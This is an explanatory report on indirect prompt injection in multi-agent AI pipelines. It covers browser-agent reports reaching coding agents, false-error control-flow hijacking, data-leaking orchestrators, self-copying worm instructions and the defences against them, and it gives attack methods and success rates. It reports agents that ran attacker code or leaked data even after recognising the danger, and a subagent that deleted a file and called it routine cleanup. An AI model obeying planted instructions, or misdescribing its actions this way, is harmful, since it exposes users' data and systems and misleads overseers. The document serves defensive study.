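# Prompt injection in agent pipelines where a browser agent's findings reach a coding agent

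## The pipeline, its four handoffs and how an instruction gets in

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads while doing that task, such as a web page, an email or a file. A person can ignore the wrong answer that an injection produces in a chatbot, but a system that can change files and run commands acts on the injected instruction, often while nobody is watching.

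Many agent systems now work in stages. One agent reads web pages and reports what it found, and another uses the report to edit code. Even if the first agent has very little power, an attacker's words on a web page can pass through its report to the second agent, which can edit the code.

### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or delete a file. It takes a passage, computes a likely next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the end and repeats.

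An agent is a model plus a program that lets it act. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are functions such as fetching an address or running a command. To use one, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, as text in an agreed format. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model works from. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it reaches a stopping point. Willison considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems another model does.

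The context window is all the text a model can refer to when writing its next response. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to working memory. Messages, replies and tool results accumulate in it, and on several Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, enough for several books. A page that an agent fetched at the start of a job is therefore normally still there many steps later. *AgentSys* (2026) identifies this persistence as a critical aspect of indirect injection, in which planted text enters the agent's working memory along with the useful content around it.

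### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string, and the model could not reliably tell where one ended and the other began.

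The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and poorly written software runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, then added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

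In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests prompt injection can be fully fixed. A language model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token.

Model makers try to distinguish the parts of the stream by wrapping each in role tags, which mark it as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own output or the result of a tool call. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the model treats tool output, including web pages, as information rather than commands. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, so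 the model has to learn to respect them, and Ye and colleagues found that it learns to do so only loosely.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages in different tags, so the classifiers could detect only the tag's effect. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request, even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. Outsiders cannot read the internals of closed commercial models, so they cannot take this measurement on most products people use. The finding is nevertheless consistent with the paper's observation that models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks still fail against determined human testers.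 Those models may have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning that a web page has no authority to give them instructions.

In Goodside's examples the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, where the attacker doesn't interact with the system but plants text where the system is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a page open in the browser could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see that text. They argued that having a model process outside material it has retrieved is comparable to running a stranger's code.

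### A payments library and four handoffs

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to accept a new kind of card. The developer asks an AI system to add support for a payments library, a ready-made piece of software that handles the card and whose documentation is on a public web page. An orchestrator, the agent or program that decides which agent acts next, sends a browser agent to read the page and write a report. A coding agent uses the report to edit the shop's repository, the folder that holds its code and the history of every change. Human reviewers look over the change, and an automated build downloads the packages the code needs, runs tests and prepares the result for release.

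Commercial tools already work much like this. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding tool, delegates side tasks to subagents, each with its own context window, tools and permissions. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent ordinarily receives one written prompt and sends back only its final message. The same page defines a code reviewer that can read and search files but not change them, and a test runner that can execute commands.

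Text or code changes hands four times on the way from the web page to the build.

| Handoff | What crosses | Who controls it | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Page to browser agent | The text of the page, including parts a visitor may not see | The site's owner, and anybody else who can post there | The browser agent can open pages and write a report |
| 2. Report to coding agent | A summary in free-form text | The browser agent, working from the page | The sender can change nothing; the recipient has write access |
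| 3. Coding agent to files and commands | Edits and commands | The coding agent, working from everything in its context window | Whatever the developer granted, within the sandbox if there is one |
| 4. Changed code to reviewers and automated build | The edited files and the list of packages to download | The coding agent, plus the authors of those packages | Reviewers can accept the change; the build can run it, often with secret keys at hand |

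(A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach.)

The attacker directly controls text only at handoff 1, and does not have to own the site. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents on a working replica of an online store, where the simulated attacker could write only in places open to ordinary reviewers and sellers. Planted text achieved its goal in 42% to 69% of attempts, depending on the pairing of browser agent (two were tested) and model (GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). Both models date from 2025 and a shop is not a documentation site, so the figures do not carry over to the payments library. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half the runs while leaving the user's own task largely intact. That result does seem relevant to the library, because it shows that an agent can do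 what the attacker wants and still return work that looks complete.

### One unneeded dependency, from page to build

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's code to include one extra dependency, an outside package that a program downloads and relies on. The package is harmless, and the payments library does not need it. To get it installed, the attacker adds an instruction to the genuine installation notes on the documentation page.

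At handoff 1 the browser agent fetches the page, and the attacker's instruction enters its context window alongside the assignment. The agent might obey the instruction and distort its report to suit the attacker; *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists suppressed and falsified information among the things malicious page content can produce. But an agent asked to summarise the installation steps can also pass the instruction on without obeying it, by listing the extra package because the page does. By the strict definition no injection has happened yet, since the agent did what the orchestrator asked, but the attacker's instruction is now one stage closer to the code.

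At handoff 2, an instruction that a stranger wrote on a web page becomes a finding in the browser agent's report. The browser agent states it in its own plain prose, possibly without mentioning where it came from, and the coding agent's assignment is to use the findings. Anthropic acknowledges this danger for Claude Code, where a subagent may have read web pages the user never reviewed, and text from those pages can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation. Claude Code therefore scans each report for certain suspicious patterns and marks them, but the scan does not remove anything or judge whether the content is malicious. Anthropic warns that it is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise describes how attackers exploit freely generated text passed between steps, and recommends replacing it with fixed fields, which reduce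 the risk without eliminating it.

At handoff 3 the coding agent adds a line to the project's list of packages and runs the install command. A permission check on these actions would allow them, because the agent needs both to install the payments library. Blocking them to keep out the extra package would block the real job too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a coding agent can also get a package installed without running the install itself. It can mention the package in the code and leave the developer to download it when the program fails to compile. Asking the user to confirm every download would not catch this, because the agent never asks to download anything.

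At handoff 4, people are involved for the first time, if anyone reviews the change at all. Reviewers see two new packages where they expected one, in a long list of edits that otherwise do what the developer wanted. If they accept the change, the automated build downloads both packages and runs the result. In this example, the extra package only adds clutter to the shop's software. A hostile package in its place would run the attacker's code on the build machine, which may also hold the keys used to publish that software.

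The attack can fail at any step. The browser agent may leave the package out, the coding agent may notice that nothing uses it, or a reviewer may ask what it is for. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) report an attack that failed in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their pipeline has a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that approves or rejects tasks and an executor that acts. They put a forged approval into a retrieved document, and the researcher passed it on in its summary. The forgery did not get any unsafe task executed over 60 tasks, repeated three times, even with the executor's own authorization checks switched off.

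The forged approval still had an effect. The validator treated it as suspicious and rejected 59% of the legitimate tasks (49% with the checks on, a difference Safin and colleagues attribute to variation in the validator's judgment). The planted text crossed the handoff and changed what the next agent did, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the work. These results come from one model and one rather conspicuous kind of lie. An installation step would not invite the same suspicion as an unrequested claim of approval, and researchers at Cornell Tech used false error reports to get other agents to run an attacker's code.

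### The confused deputy

The browser agent in this example never has write access, and the attack doesn't need it to. The browser agent contributes only a sentence, and the attack relies on the coding agent's write access, which the developer granted for a legitimate purpose.

Computer security has long called this arrangement a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. Tymshare's operators gave a compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. A user who had no right to change the billing records gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

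Hardy explains that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't express which one it was using for a given action. No single part of the compiler was wrong. Adding rules didn't help much, and by the end the conditions under which a program could open a file took fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write down. Hardy's solution was to combine the reference to a file with the permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a reference that carried the user's own permission, so the user couldn't direct it to write to a file they had no permission to write to themselves.

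The coding agent is in the compiler's position because it has the right to add packages to the shop's code and uses that right to add one named by the page's author, who has no such right. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the same comparison for single agents, which can use local files and stored credentials that the attacker cannot reach directly. Safin and colleagues extend the comparison to chains in which a less privileged agent retrieves, summarises and forwards material to a more privileged one.

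David C thinks prompt injection is closer to a confused deputy problem than to SQL injection, but that the comparison makes it look too easy to fix. A programmer can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and says designers can only reduce the chance of an attack succeeding and the damage it does. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

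If the rule were applied strictly, a coding agent that has read a report drawn from a public web page would have only the privileges of whoever wrote the page. That person has none in the shop's repository, so the agent could never install the payments library. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are slightly less strict. They require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, and they count an output that manipulates a later agent as a risk of the same kind. A read-only browser agent meets this requirement in its own actions, but whether its output could manipulate the coding agent depends entirely on what its report can contain.

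### One agent or two

Using a single agent for everything would be simpler and would remove handoff 2, but it would expose the agent that edits and runs code to the page's exact wording, including hidden passages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine such an assistant, which reads online documentation, installs packages and commits code in one context window. The exposure lasts as long as the page stays in that window. The agent has to follow an injected instruction only once for the attack to succeed, and it can do so many steps after reading the page.

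Splitting the work between agents reduces some of the risk. The coding agent sees only the browser agent's summary of a page, so a hidden passage has to make it into that summary before it can reach an agent with write access. A hijacked browser agent cannot run commands itself. A designer can also add a check on the report before the coding agent reads it.

Splitting the work between agents can also hide where text came from. A single agent receives the page inside a tool tag, which marks it as outside material, even if the mark has little effect on the model's behavior. In a pipeline, the browser agent can drop that mark when it rewrites the page as a report. The validator in Safin and colleagues' tests worked from such a summary, with no information about its source.

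Developers adopted the split mainly for reasons other than defence. Anthropic's documentation mentions restricting a subagent's tools, but the first benefit it lists is keeping search results and logs from filling up the main conversation. A summary written to save space keeps whatever looks relevant to the task, such as an installation step.

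## The Cornell Tech experiments: a web page that made other agents run code

Browser agents also report failures, such as a documentation page that won't load, so that the orchestrator can decide whether to try again, look elsewhere or bring in another agent. In March 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attacker can fake such a failure. They planted false error messages in web pages and files, and in many trials, teams of agents that came across these messages ran the attacker's code.

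The researchers called this control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a program's operations run. The programmer specifies that order in conventional software, but in many agent systems a model decides it during the job, based on what the other agents report. An attacker who can shape a report can therefore affect which agent acts next and what instructions it receives.

### Data and metadata

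Triedman and colleagues distinguish data from metadata. Data is the content the job is about, such as the installation steps for the payments library. Metadata is information about the job itself, such as a status report or an error message, which the orchestrator relies on to plan. For example, the orchestrator needs a new plan if the browser agent reports that the documentation page requires a login, but not if the agent reports that the library comes in two versions.

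Both kinds of information arrive as free-form text in the same report. The attacker's page loads normally, but it contains a passage worded like an error message, along with a supposed fix. The software that fetched the page handles this passage as ordinary content. But the browser agent's model reports that it ran into an error, and from then on the orchestrator treats the attacker's text as metadata.

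The orchestrator has little reason to doubt the report. It has not seen the page, and browser agents meet real errors all the time, so an orchestrator that disregarded them would often get stuck. The browser agent is also reporting an error message it really did find. But it is wrong about where the message came from, and the orchestrator cannot check that from the report alone.

### From the page to the code executor

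The attack can start with a harmless request, such as summarizing a web page. The orchestrator gives the job to the browser agent, which opens the page and finds the false error. According to the page, the content will be available once someone runs a piece of code. The browser agent has no tool for running code, so it reports the problem and the suggested fix.

The orchestrator still has to deliver a summary, and the fix looks like the next step towards it. It therefore sends the code to the code executor, an agent that runs code it receives from other agents. The attacker's text has now passed from the page through the browser agent and the orchestrator to an agent with write access. If the executor runs on the user's own computer, the attacker can do whatever the agent's account permits. If it runs inside a container, an isolated environment for running software, the attacker can still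 steal any sensitive data the user has put there.

This is another confused deputy. Unlike the payments job, a summary requires no code, so the attacker has to bring in an agent that the job did not need. A designer could block that by deciding, before any agent reads the page, whether the job may involve running code. That rule would not help with the payments library, where the job does involve running code.

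### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building agent teams, Microsoft's AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. CrewAI and MetaGPT give agents job-like roles. The researchers ran AutoGen with three orchestrators. Magentic-One uses a model to draw up a plan and track progress, Selector uses a model to pick which agent goes next, and Round-Robin has the agents take turns in a fixed order. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers delivered the attacks through local files and the web, where the variants included a redirect, a single page and an image. They ran each variant ten times.

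The experiments also included two baselines, one with ordinary prompt-injection templates and one with direct requests for the harmful action. The ordinary templates succeeded in 0 to 1% of attempts, far less often than the false errors. With GPT-4o, web attacks got the attacker's code to run in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time.

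The paper's average success rates for the web attack across models need correcting upward. It reports 45% to 64%, but for AutoGen it appears to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files. The model-by-model results give web averages of about 67% for Magentic-One, 70% for Selector and 77% for Round-Robin. MetaGPT's average is 48.5% rather than the reported 45%. The preprint's second version repeats the errors. The abstract of the version presented at COLM, a conference on language models, gives the range for GPT-4o but no overall averages.

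With only ten trials per variant, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The averages are steadier because they pool several models and page types, but the differences between the three AutoGen orchestrators could still be due to chance. The gap between the false errors and the ordinary templates is much too large to be due to chance.

Round-Robin's 77% attack success rate counts somewhat against the idea that the attack works by hijacking an orchestrator. Its agents share one conversation and take turns in a fixed order, so no model chooses who acts next for an attacker to influence. The attack still worked at least as well as it did with Magentic-One. A false error can apparently reach the code executor just by being in the conversation when the executor's turn comes. Fixing the order of the agents therefore gives little protection if every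 agent still reads everything.

### Agents that recognised the danger

In some of the Cornell Tech runs, the system ran the code even though an agent had recognised that the content was unsafe or refused to act on it. A refusal does not stop a job in these systems, because the orchestrator receives it as a message and can turn to another agent if the task is unfinished.

Recognizing an attack doesn't always stop a single agent either. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave malicious requests to 18 models with command-line access. Five of the models identified the request as malicious in their reasoning and then carried it out. Teams of agents have an additional weakness, because the agent that notices the danger may not be the one that can prevent it.

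More recently, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested whether agents would upload a user's login session to an attacker's site. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the session leaked in 23 of 72 runs, yet 94% of runs ended with an explicit warning to the user about the attack, so at least 19 of the 23 leaks were followed by a warning. A user warned after a leak can still log out and start a new session, but a warning is much less useful after malicious code has run.

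### Whether this is prompt injection

Triedman and colleagues argue that their attack succeeds even when the individual agents are not susceptible to direct or indirect prompt injection. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and described it as "a variant of prompt injection". The firm gave no success rates, but its demonstrations show that the problem extends beyond the frameworks tested at Cornell Tech.

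Trail of Bits describes this better. An orchestrator that was asked for a summary but has the attacker's code run has followed the attacker instead of its assigned task. The browser agent is harder to judge, since it may only have passed on what it found.

The low baseline shows only that certain stock templates rarely worked, not that the agents resist injection. A false error message is another way of wording an injection, and evidently a more persuasive one. It may also benefit from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, although Ye and colleagues did not test this.

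A fairer test would deliver the same text both to a single agent and to a team of agents. Lupinacci and colleagues came close to this when they sent malicious instructions to 18 models in a direct prompt, in a retrieved document and through another agent. The direct prompt worked on 17 models and the document on 15. The attack worked on all 18 when one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent with access to the command line. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which had resisted the document.

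These figures sound worse than they are, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if the attack worked once in up to 18 attempts. They attribute the result to trust between agents, but the second agent may have had no special trust in other AI systems and just lacked the information it needed to refuse. Its only job was to execute whatever the first agent sent, and it received the command without the suspicious document around it.

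So control-flow hijacking looks like indirect prompt injection that exploits handoffs, and the claim that it is something else is overstated. The practical point behind the claim, which holds up better, is that a developer who finds that each agent resists injected instructions when tested alone has not learned much about what the agents will do together.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were already ageing when the Cornell Tech paper appeared. Malla and Siby offer a closer comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They gave the same jobs to a single agent with every tool and to a CrewAI team that divided the tools among specialists. The attacker controlled only web content. Newer models have since replaced all four. The attacks also aimed at theft and disruption, so the results do not show how often the tested models would run an attacker's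 code.

In the scenario most like the Cornell Tech attack, the user asks for a purchase and tells the system to look online for fixes if anything goes wrong. The shop's checkout page returns an error. The team's shopping agent asks its research agent for help, and the research agent finds an attacker's forum post with a false fix. The fix involves saving the user's session details, which prove that the user is logged in, and uploading them to a site the attacker owns. A file agent saves the details to a file and uploads it in separate assignments, and by the second it no longer has the information that the file is sensitive.

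Here the error is real and only the fix is false. The user has also told the system to apply fixes from strangers, which makes the attack easier than it was at Cornell Tech. In another scenario, an email link leads to a copy of Amazon's login page at a different web address, and the attack succeeds if an agent enters the user's saved password. The table gives the share of the 36 runs for each setup in which the attacker obtained the complete session or password.

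| Model | False fix: team | False fix: one agent | False login page: team | False login page: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 6% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 58% | 69% | 11% |

Splitting the work among agents made the false fix far more effective against Sonnet 4.6 and the false login page far more effective against GPT-5.4. The Sonnet figure understates the effect because a third of the runs included extra safety instructions that stopped the attack completely. Without those instructions, the team leaked the session in 21 of 24 runs and the single agent in 2 of 24.

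GPT-5.2 resisted the false fix better as a team, but the reasons aren't reassuring. Malla and Siby examined the logs for both GPT models and found that 22 of the 26 failed attacks on teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that the team lacked a necessary tool. The same mistake would have ruined a legitimate job, so a developer who improved the team's coordination might well make it easier to attack.

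Trail of Bits wrote in 2025 that more capable models showed higher attack rates. The newer results are more mixed. The team using Sonnet 4.6 resisted the false fix somewhat better than the one using Sonnet 4.5, while the team using GPT-5.4 did worse than the one using GPT-5.2.

Malla and Siby also devised an attack that works only on teams of agents, because it targets delegation. The attacker writes on one site that the shopping agent needs another agent's help with a verification step, and on a second site that the other agent must hand the job back. The two agents wait for each other and the framework crashes. With no added defences, this happened in an average of 80% of runs for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It never happened with Sonnet 4.6, which flagged the request as suspicious in 92% of runs. The attacker gains no access to anything, but can stop the agents' work.

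### Other hijacked orchestrators

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied an orchestrator that directs a database agent and an email agent. The attacker writes an instruction into a public part of a company's employee database. When somebody with access to the private part asks an innocent question, the database agent reads the instruction and retrieves employees' social security numbers. It then gets the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. The access controls work as designed, because the user is entitled to see the data.

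The database agent in this attack obeys the attacker, unlike a browser agent that only relays an error. Naik and colleagues tested five models, with 3,000 runs each. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine queries, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main setup. It complied at most about once in 78 queries when the attacker asked it to copy the data into the public database instead of emailing it.

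The researchers then mixed the two models. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the subordinates, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that obscured its purpose, so nothing obviously suspicious reached Sonnet 4. With the roles reversed, the attack always failed in four of the six test settings and succeeded at most once in 84 queries in the others. The researchers tested only one pair of models this way, but the result suggests that a developer who can use a strong model in only one role should have it read the outside text, even if the orchestrator's role seems more important.

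*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a planted instruction passed through an orchestrator to an agent that could act on it. The user had asked the system to restore a memory file from a backup, and the backup contained an instruction to delete an unimportant file. One subagent read the backup and reported the instruction without acting on it. The orchestrator then passed the backup's contents to another subagent, which saved the instruction in the system's memory, deleted the file without any independent check, and described the deletion as routine cleanup. One of the four subagents was pursuing the attack's goal, so the run is weak evidence of how a team of honest agents would behave, but it does show that the orchestrator went ahead after receiving a report that exposed the instruction.

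*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) separates attacks on messages between agents, which succeeded 31% of the time, from attacks that manipulate the orchestrator, which succeeded 28%. An attacker can manipulate the orchestrator by getting it to send a job to an unsuitable agent, such as one without the safeguards the job requires, or by corrupting the final result when the orchestrator combines the agents' work. The paper rates orchestrator attacks as the most damaging when they succeed, because one compromised agent can then affect the whole system.

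Rates like these do not transfer easily from one system to another. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,356 test cases covering six agent systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT. In a preliminary experiment, An and colleagues made a nearly perfect attack largely ineffective by changing only the agents' role descriptions and keeping the connections between agents the same. The Cornell Tech percentages may therefore depend quite heavily on how each framework described its agents' jobs. An and colleagues used models from the GPT-4o generation, and they allowed attackers to alter an agent's role or messages directly, which a web page's author normally cannot do.

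### Defences aimed at the hijack

The easiest defence is to warn the agents. Malla and Siby added instructions telling every agent to ignore directives in web content and to verify commands. This eliminated the false-fix attack for Sonnet 4.6 in both setups, and for single agents using Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The teams using Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 still leaked sessions, and the instructions barely helped the GPT-5.2 team. Single agents often stopped before they reached the attacker's post, while the teams mostly kept going, perhaps because no specialist saw enough of the job to notice that it had become strange.

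Asking agents to write out a plan before acting did not reliably help. With CrewAI's reasoning mode turned on, the false fix succeeded in 75% of the GPT-5.2 team's runs, up from 33%. In some runs, planning seems to have strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's task was a real requirement.

An and colleagues found that defences developed in simplified systems often failed in more realistic ones, and that some narrowly designed defences created new weaknesses. They propose keeping only the information in a message that serves the assigned task, instead of trying to spot suspicious messages. False errors are difficult for this approach to handle because they look like something the task requires. The approach is also less effective against attackers who adapt to it.

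Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every exchange between agents and alerting a person at once when something looks wrong. Trail of Bits would rely less on models to detect problems. It recommends attaching a record of its source to each input, adding to that record as the input moves through the system, and using ordinary software to check the record and block forbidden transitions. It places these checks in the orchestration layer because a check on one agent covers only what passes through that agent.

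*MAS-Guard* (2026) takes up part of this idea. The application's owner specifies which agents may communicate, what format their messages must have and what each agent may do. Software enforces those rules, and further checks assess whether a message's content suits the sender's role. A rule about permitted routes could stop the attack in the Trail of Bits demonstration, where the browser agent hands the job directly to the code executor. The original attack is harder to block this way because the order to run the code comes from the orchestrator, which normally has permission to give such orders. The system would have to judge the message's content. *MAS-Guard* also assumes that the orchestration layer remains trustworthy, but in a system like Magentic-One, that layer includes the model that the false error deceives.

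## Injected text that copies itself from one agent to the next

In the Cornell Tech attacks, the planted text passed through a browser agent's report and an orchestrator's instructions before it reached an agent that could run code. An agent that writes a report leaves things out and rewords much of what it keeps, so an instruction may change or disappear at each handoff, depending on how the agents pass it on.

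An injected instruction can pass from one agent to the next in three ways. An agent can quote it word for word, as it might quote an installation command. An agent can also paraphrase it as a finding or a recommendation, so that an order to install a package becomes a statement that the library needs the package. In both cases the agent may be doing its job properly. The third way is for the injected text to include an order to repeat it, which works only if each agent in turn obeys. Most of the early research dealt with this self-copying form.

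### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested self-copying text on chains of agents that used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and agents with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer then refined the answer. The planted text instructed each agent to ignore its assigned task, do a job suited to its tools and copy the whole text for the next agent.

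In the data-theft test, the reading agent passed the injected text to an agent with database access, which added private records to the text. A coding agent then wrote a program to send the records to the attacker. In the scam and malicious-link tests, the last agent showed the user the attacker's message but left out the copying instruction, so the user saw nothing odd.

Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying text with a simpler injection that told the first agent to pass one command to the second. In attacks other than data theft, when every agent could read the whole conversation, the self-copying text did about 14% better on GPT-4o and roughly three times as well on GPT-3.5. In longer data-theft chains, the simpler injection did better, probably because copying the text gave each agent another step to get wrong.

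When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often than when agents saw all of it, but the simpler injection rarely got past the second agent. So an attacker needs self-copying text mainly to reach agents further down the chain when those agents cannot see the original page. The payments pipeline has only one handoff between the agent that reads the page and the agent that edits the code.

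GPT-4o was easier to infect than the weaker GPT-3.5. Of the self-copying attacks that failed on GPT-4o, 66% failed because the model ignored the planted text, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Failures on GPT-3.5 were more likely to come from mistakes, such as copying the text incompletely. The paper describes these percentages as shares of all attacks, but they come from a breakdown of failures and make more sense as shares of failures.

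Lee and Tiwari's defence began each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so that the next agent would not mistake it for a user's request. These tags alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. They brought it down to 3% when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and stopped every attack when combined with special symbols that marked agents' text. The symbols alone let 76% of attacks through once the researchers had adapted their attacks to them. All the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may do better.

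In the payments pipeline, a tag naming the browser agent as the report's author would be accurate but not very useful, because the coding agent already has that information. The tag wouldn't show that one sentence in the report came from a stranger's web page.

### The email worm and its filter

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, applied the same idea to email assistants that look up old messages for context when they draft new ones. The attacker sends one email containing self-copying text. If the assistant later retrieves that email while drafting a message to someone else, the draft can include the text along with private information from other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and may later copy the text into another draft.

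The researchers built their own assistant and tested it on emails from the energy company Enron. When the assistant used 20 old emails as context, the attack worked in about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts it wrote. They then simulated chains of 20 employees, in which each assistant was certain to retrieve the infected email. The injected text kept copying itself and stealing data in over 90% of cases until the 11th hop, and in 40% to 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the assistant read. The success rate also varied by model, staying near 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

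Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies, so they may have missed reworded instructions that still worked. They also built a filter that looks for copying by comparing each draft with the emails the assistant read and flagging suspicious overlap. In the main test, it caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, without another call to a language model. They did not test the filter against attackers who knew about it.

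Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a public version of the filter on replies written by GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The filter missed 8 of the 19 replies that carried a working instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, mostly ones where the user had asked the assistant to quote a message or reuse a template. Half of the legitimate tasks involved such copying, so the false-alarm rate would presumably be lower for ordinary email. But a browser agent reporting installation steps should copy commands exactly, so such a filter could flag its most accurate reports.

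### How far instructions travel with newer models

Xiao's test produced 19 working instructions in 72 attempts. Each attempt used three agents in a row, and the planted text was an instruction to do a small sum with a number from the agent's own task and pass the procedure on. Xiao counted the instruction as working only if both later agents got the right answer for their own numbers, so neither could succeed by copying an old result. With GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, none of the 72 attempts worked. Sol had some time to reason before answering and Luna had none, which may explain part of the difference.

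*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared text that agents rewrite with text that stays fixed. It tested infections passing between personal assistants on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, over at most five hops. When the assistants shared a link to the attacker's page, each hop succeeded 86% of the time and the average chain lasted 4.1 hops. With an add-on package containing the instruction, the figures were 96% and 4.8 hops. When the assistants had to write out the instruction themselves, they were 74% and 3.0 hops.

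The rewritten instructions became vaguer and sounded less authoritative as they passed between agents, so a coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) likewise describes how summaries and paraphrases can drop procedural details and the instruction to copy. These losses are serious for a worm because every later copy inherits them. An attacker who only wants a coding agent to add one package doesn't need the authoritative tone or the copying instruction, as long as the package's name gets through.

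*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured propagation between assistants that belong to different people and never communicate directly. One assistant reads a poisoned document and saves the injected instruction in its memory. It later writes the instruction into another document, which its user shares with somebody else. In the main experiments, the assistants also sent their documents to a service run by the attacker, which reinserted an intact copy of the injected text. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack reached each hop.

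| Model | Attacker restores the text | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Yes | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 38% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

The last row is closest to an ordinary summary because nothing repairs the text between agents. It cannot be compared directly with the rows above because it uses a different model and a stricter count, in which an assistant had to retain both the attacker's goal and the instruction to spread it. In the other rows, retaining the goal was enough. The simulations ended while many chains were still going, so the later columns understate how far the attack could have spread.

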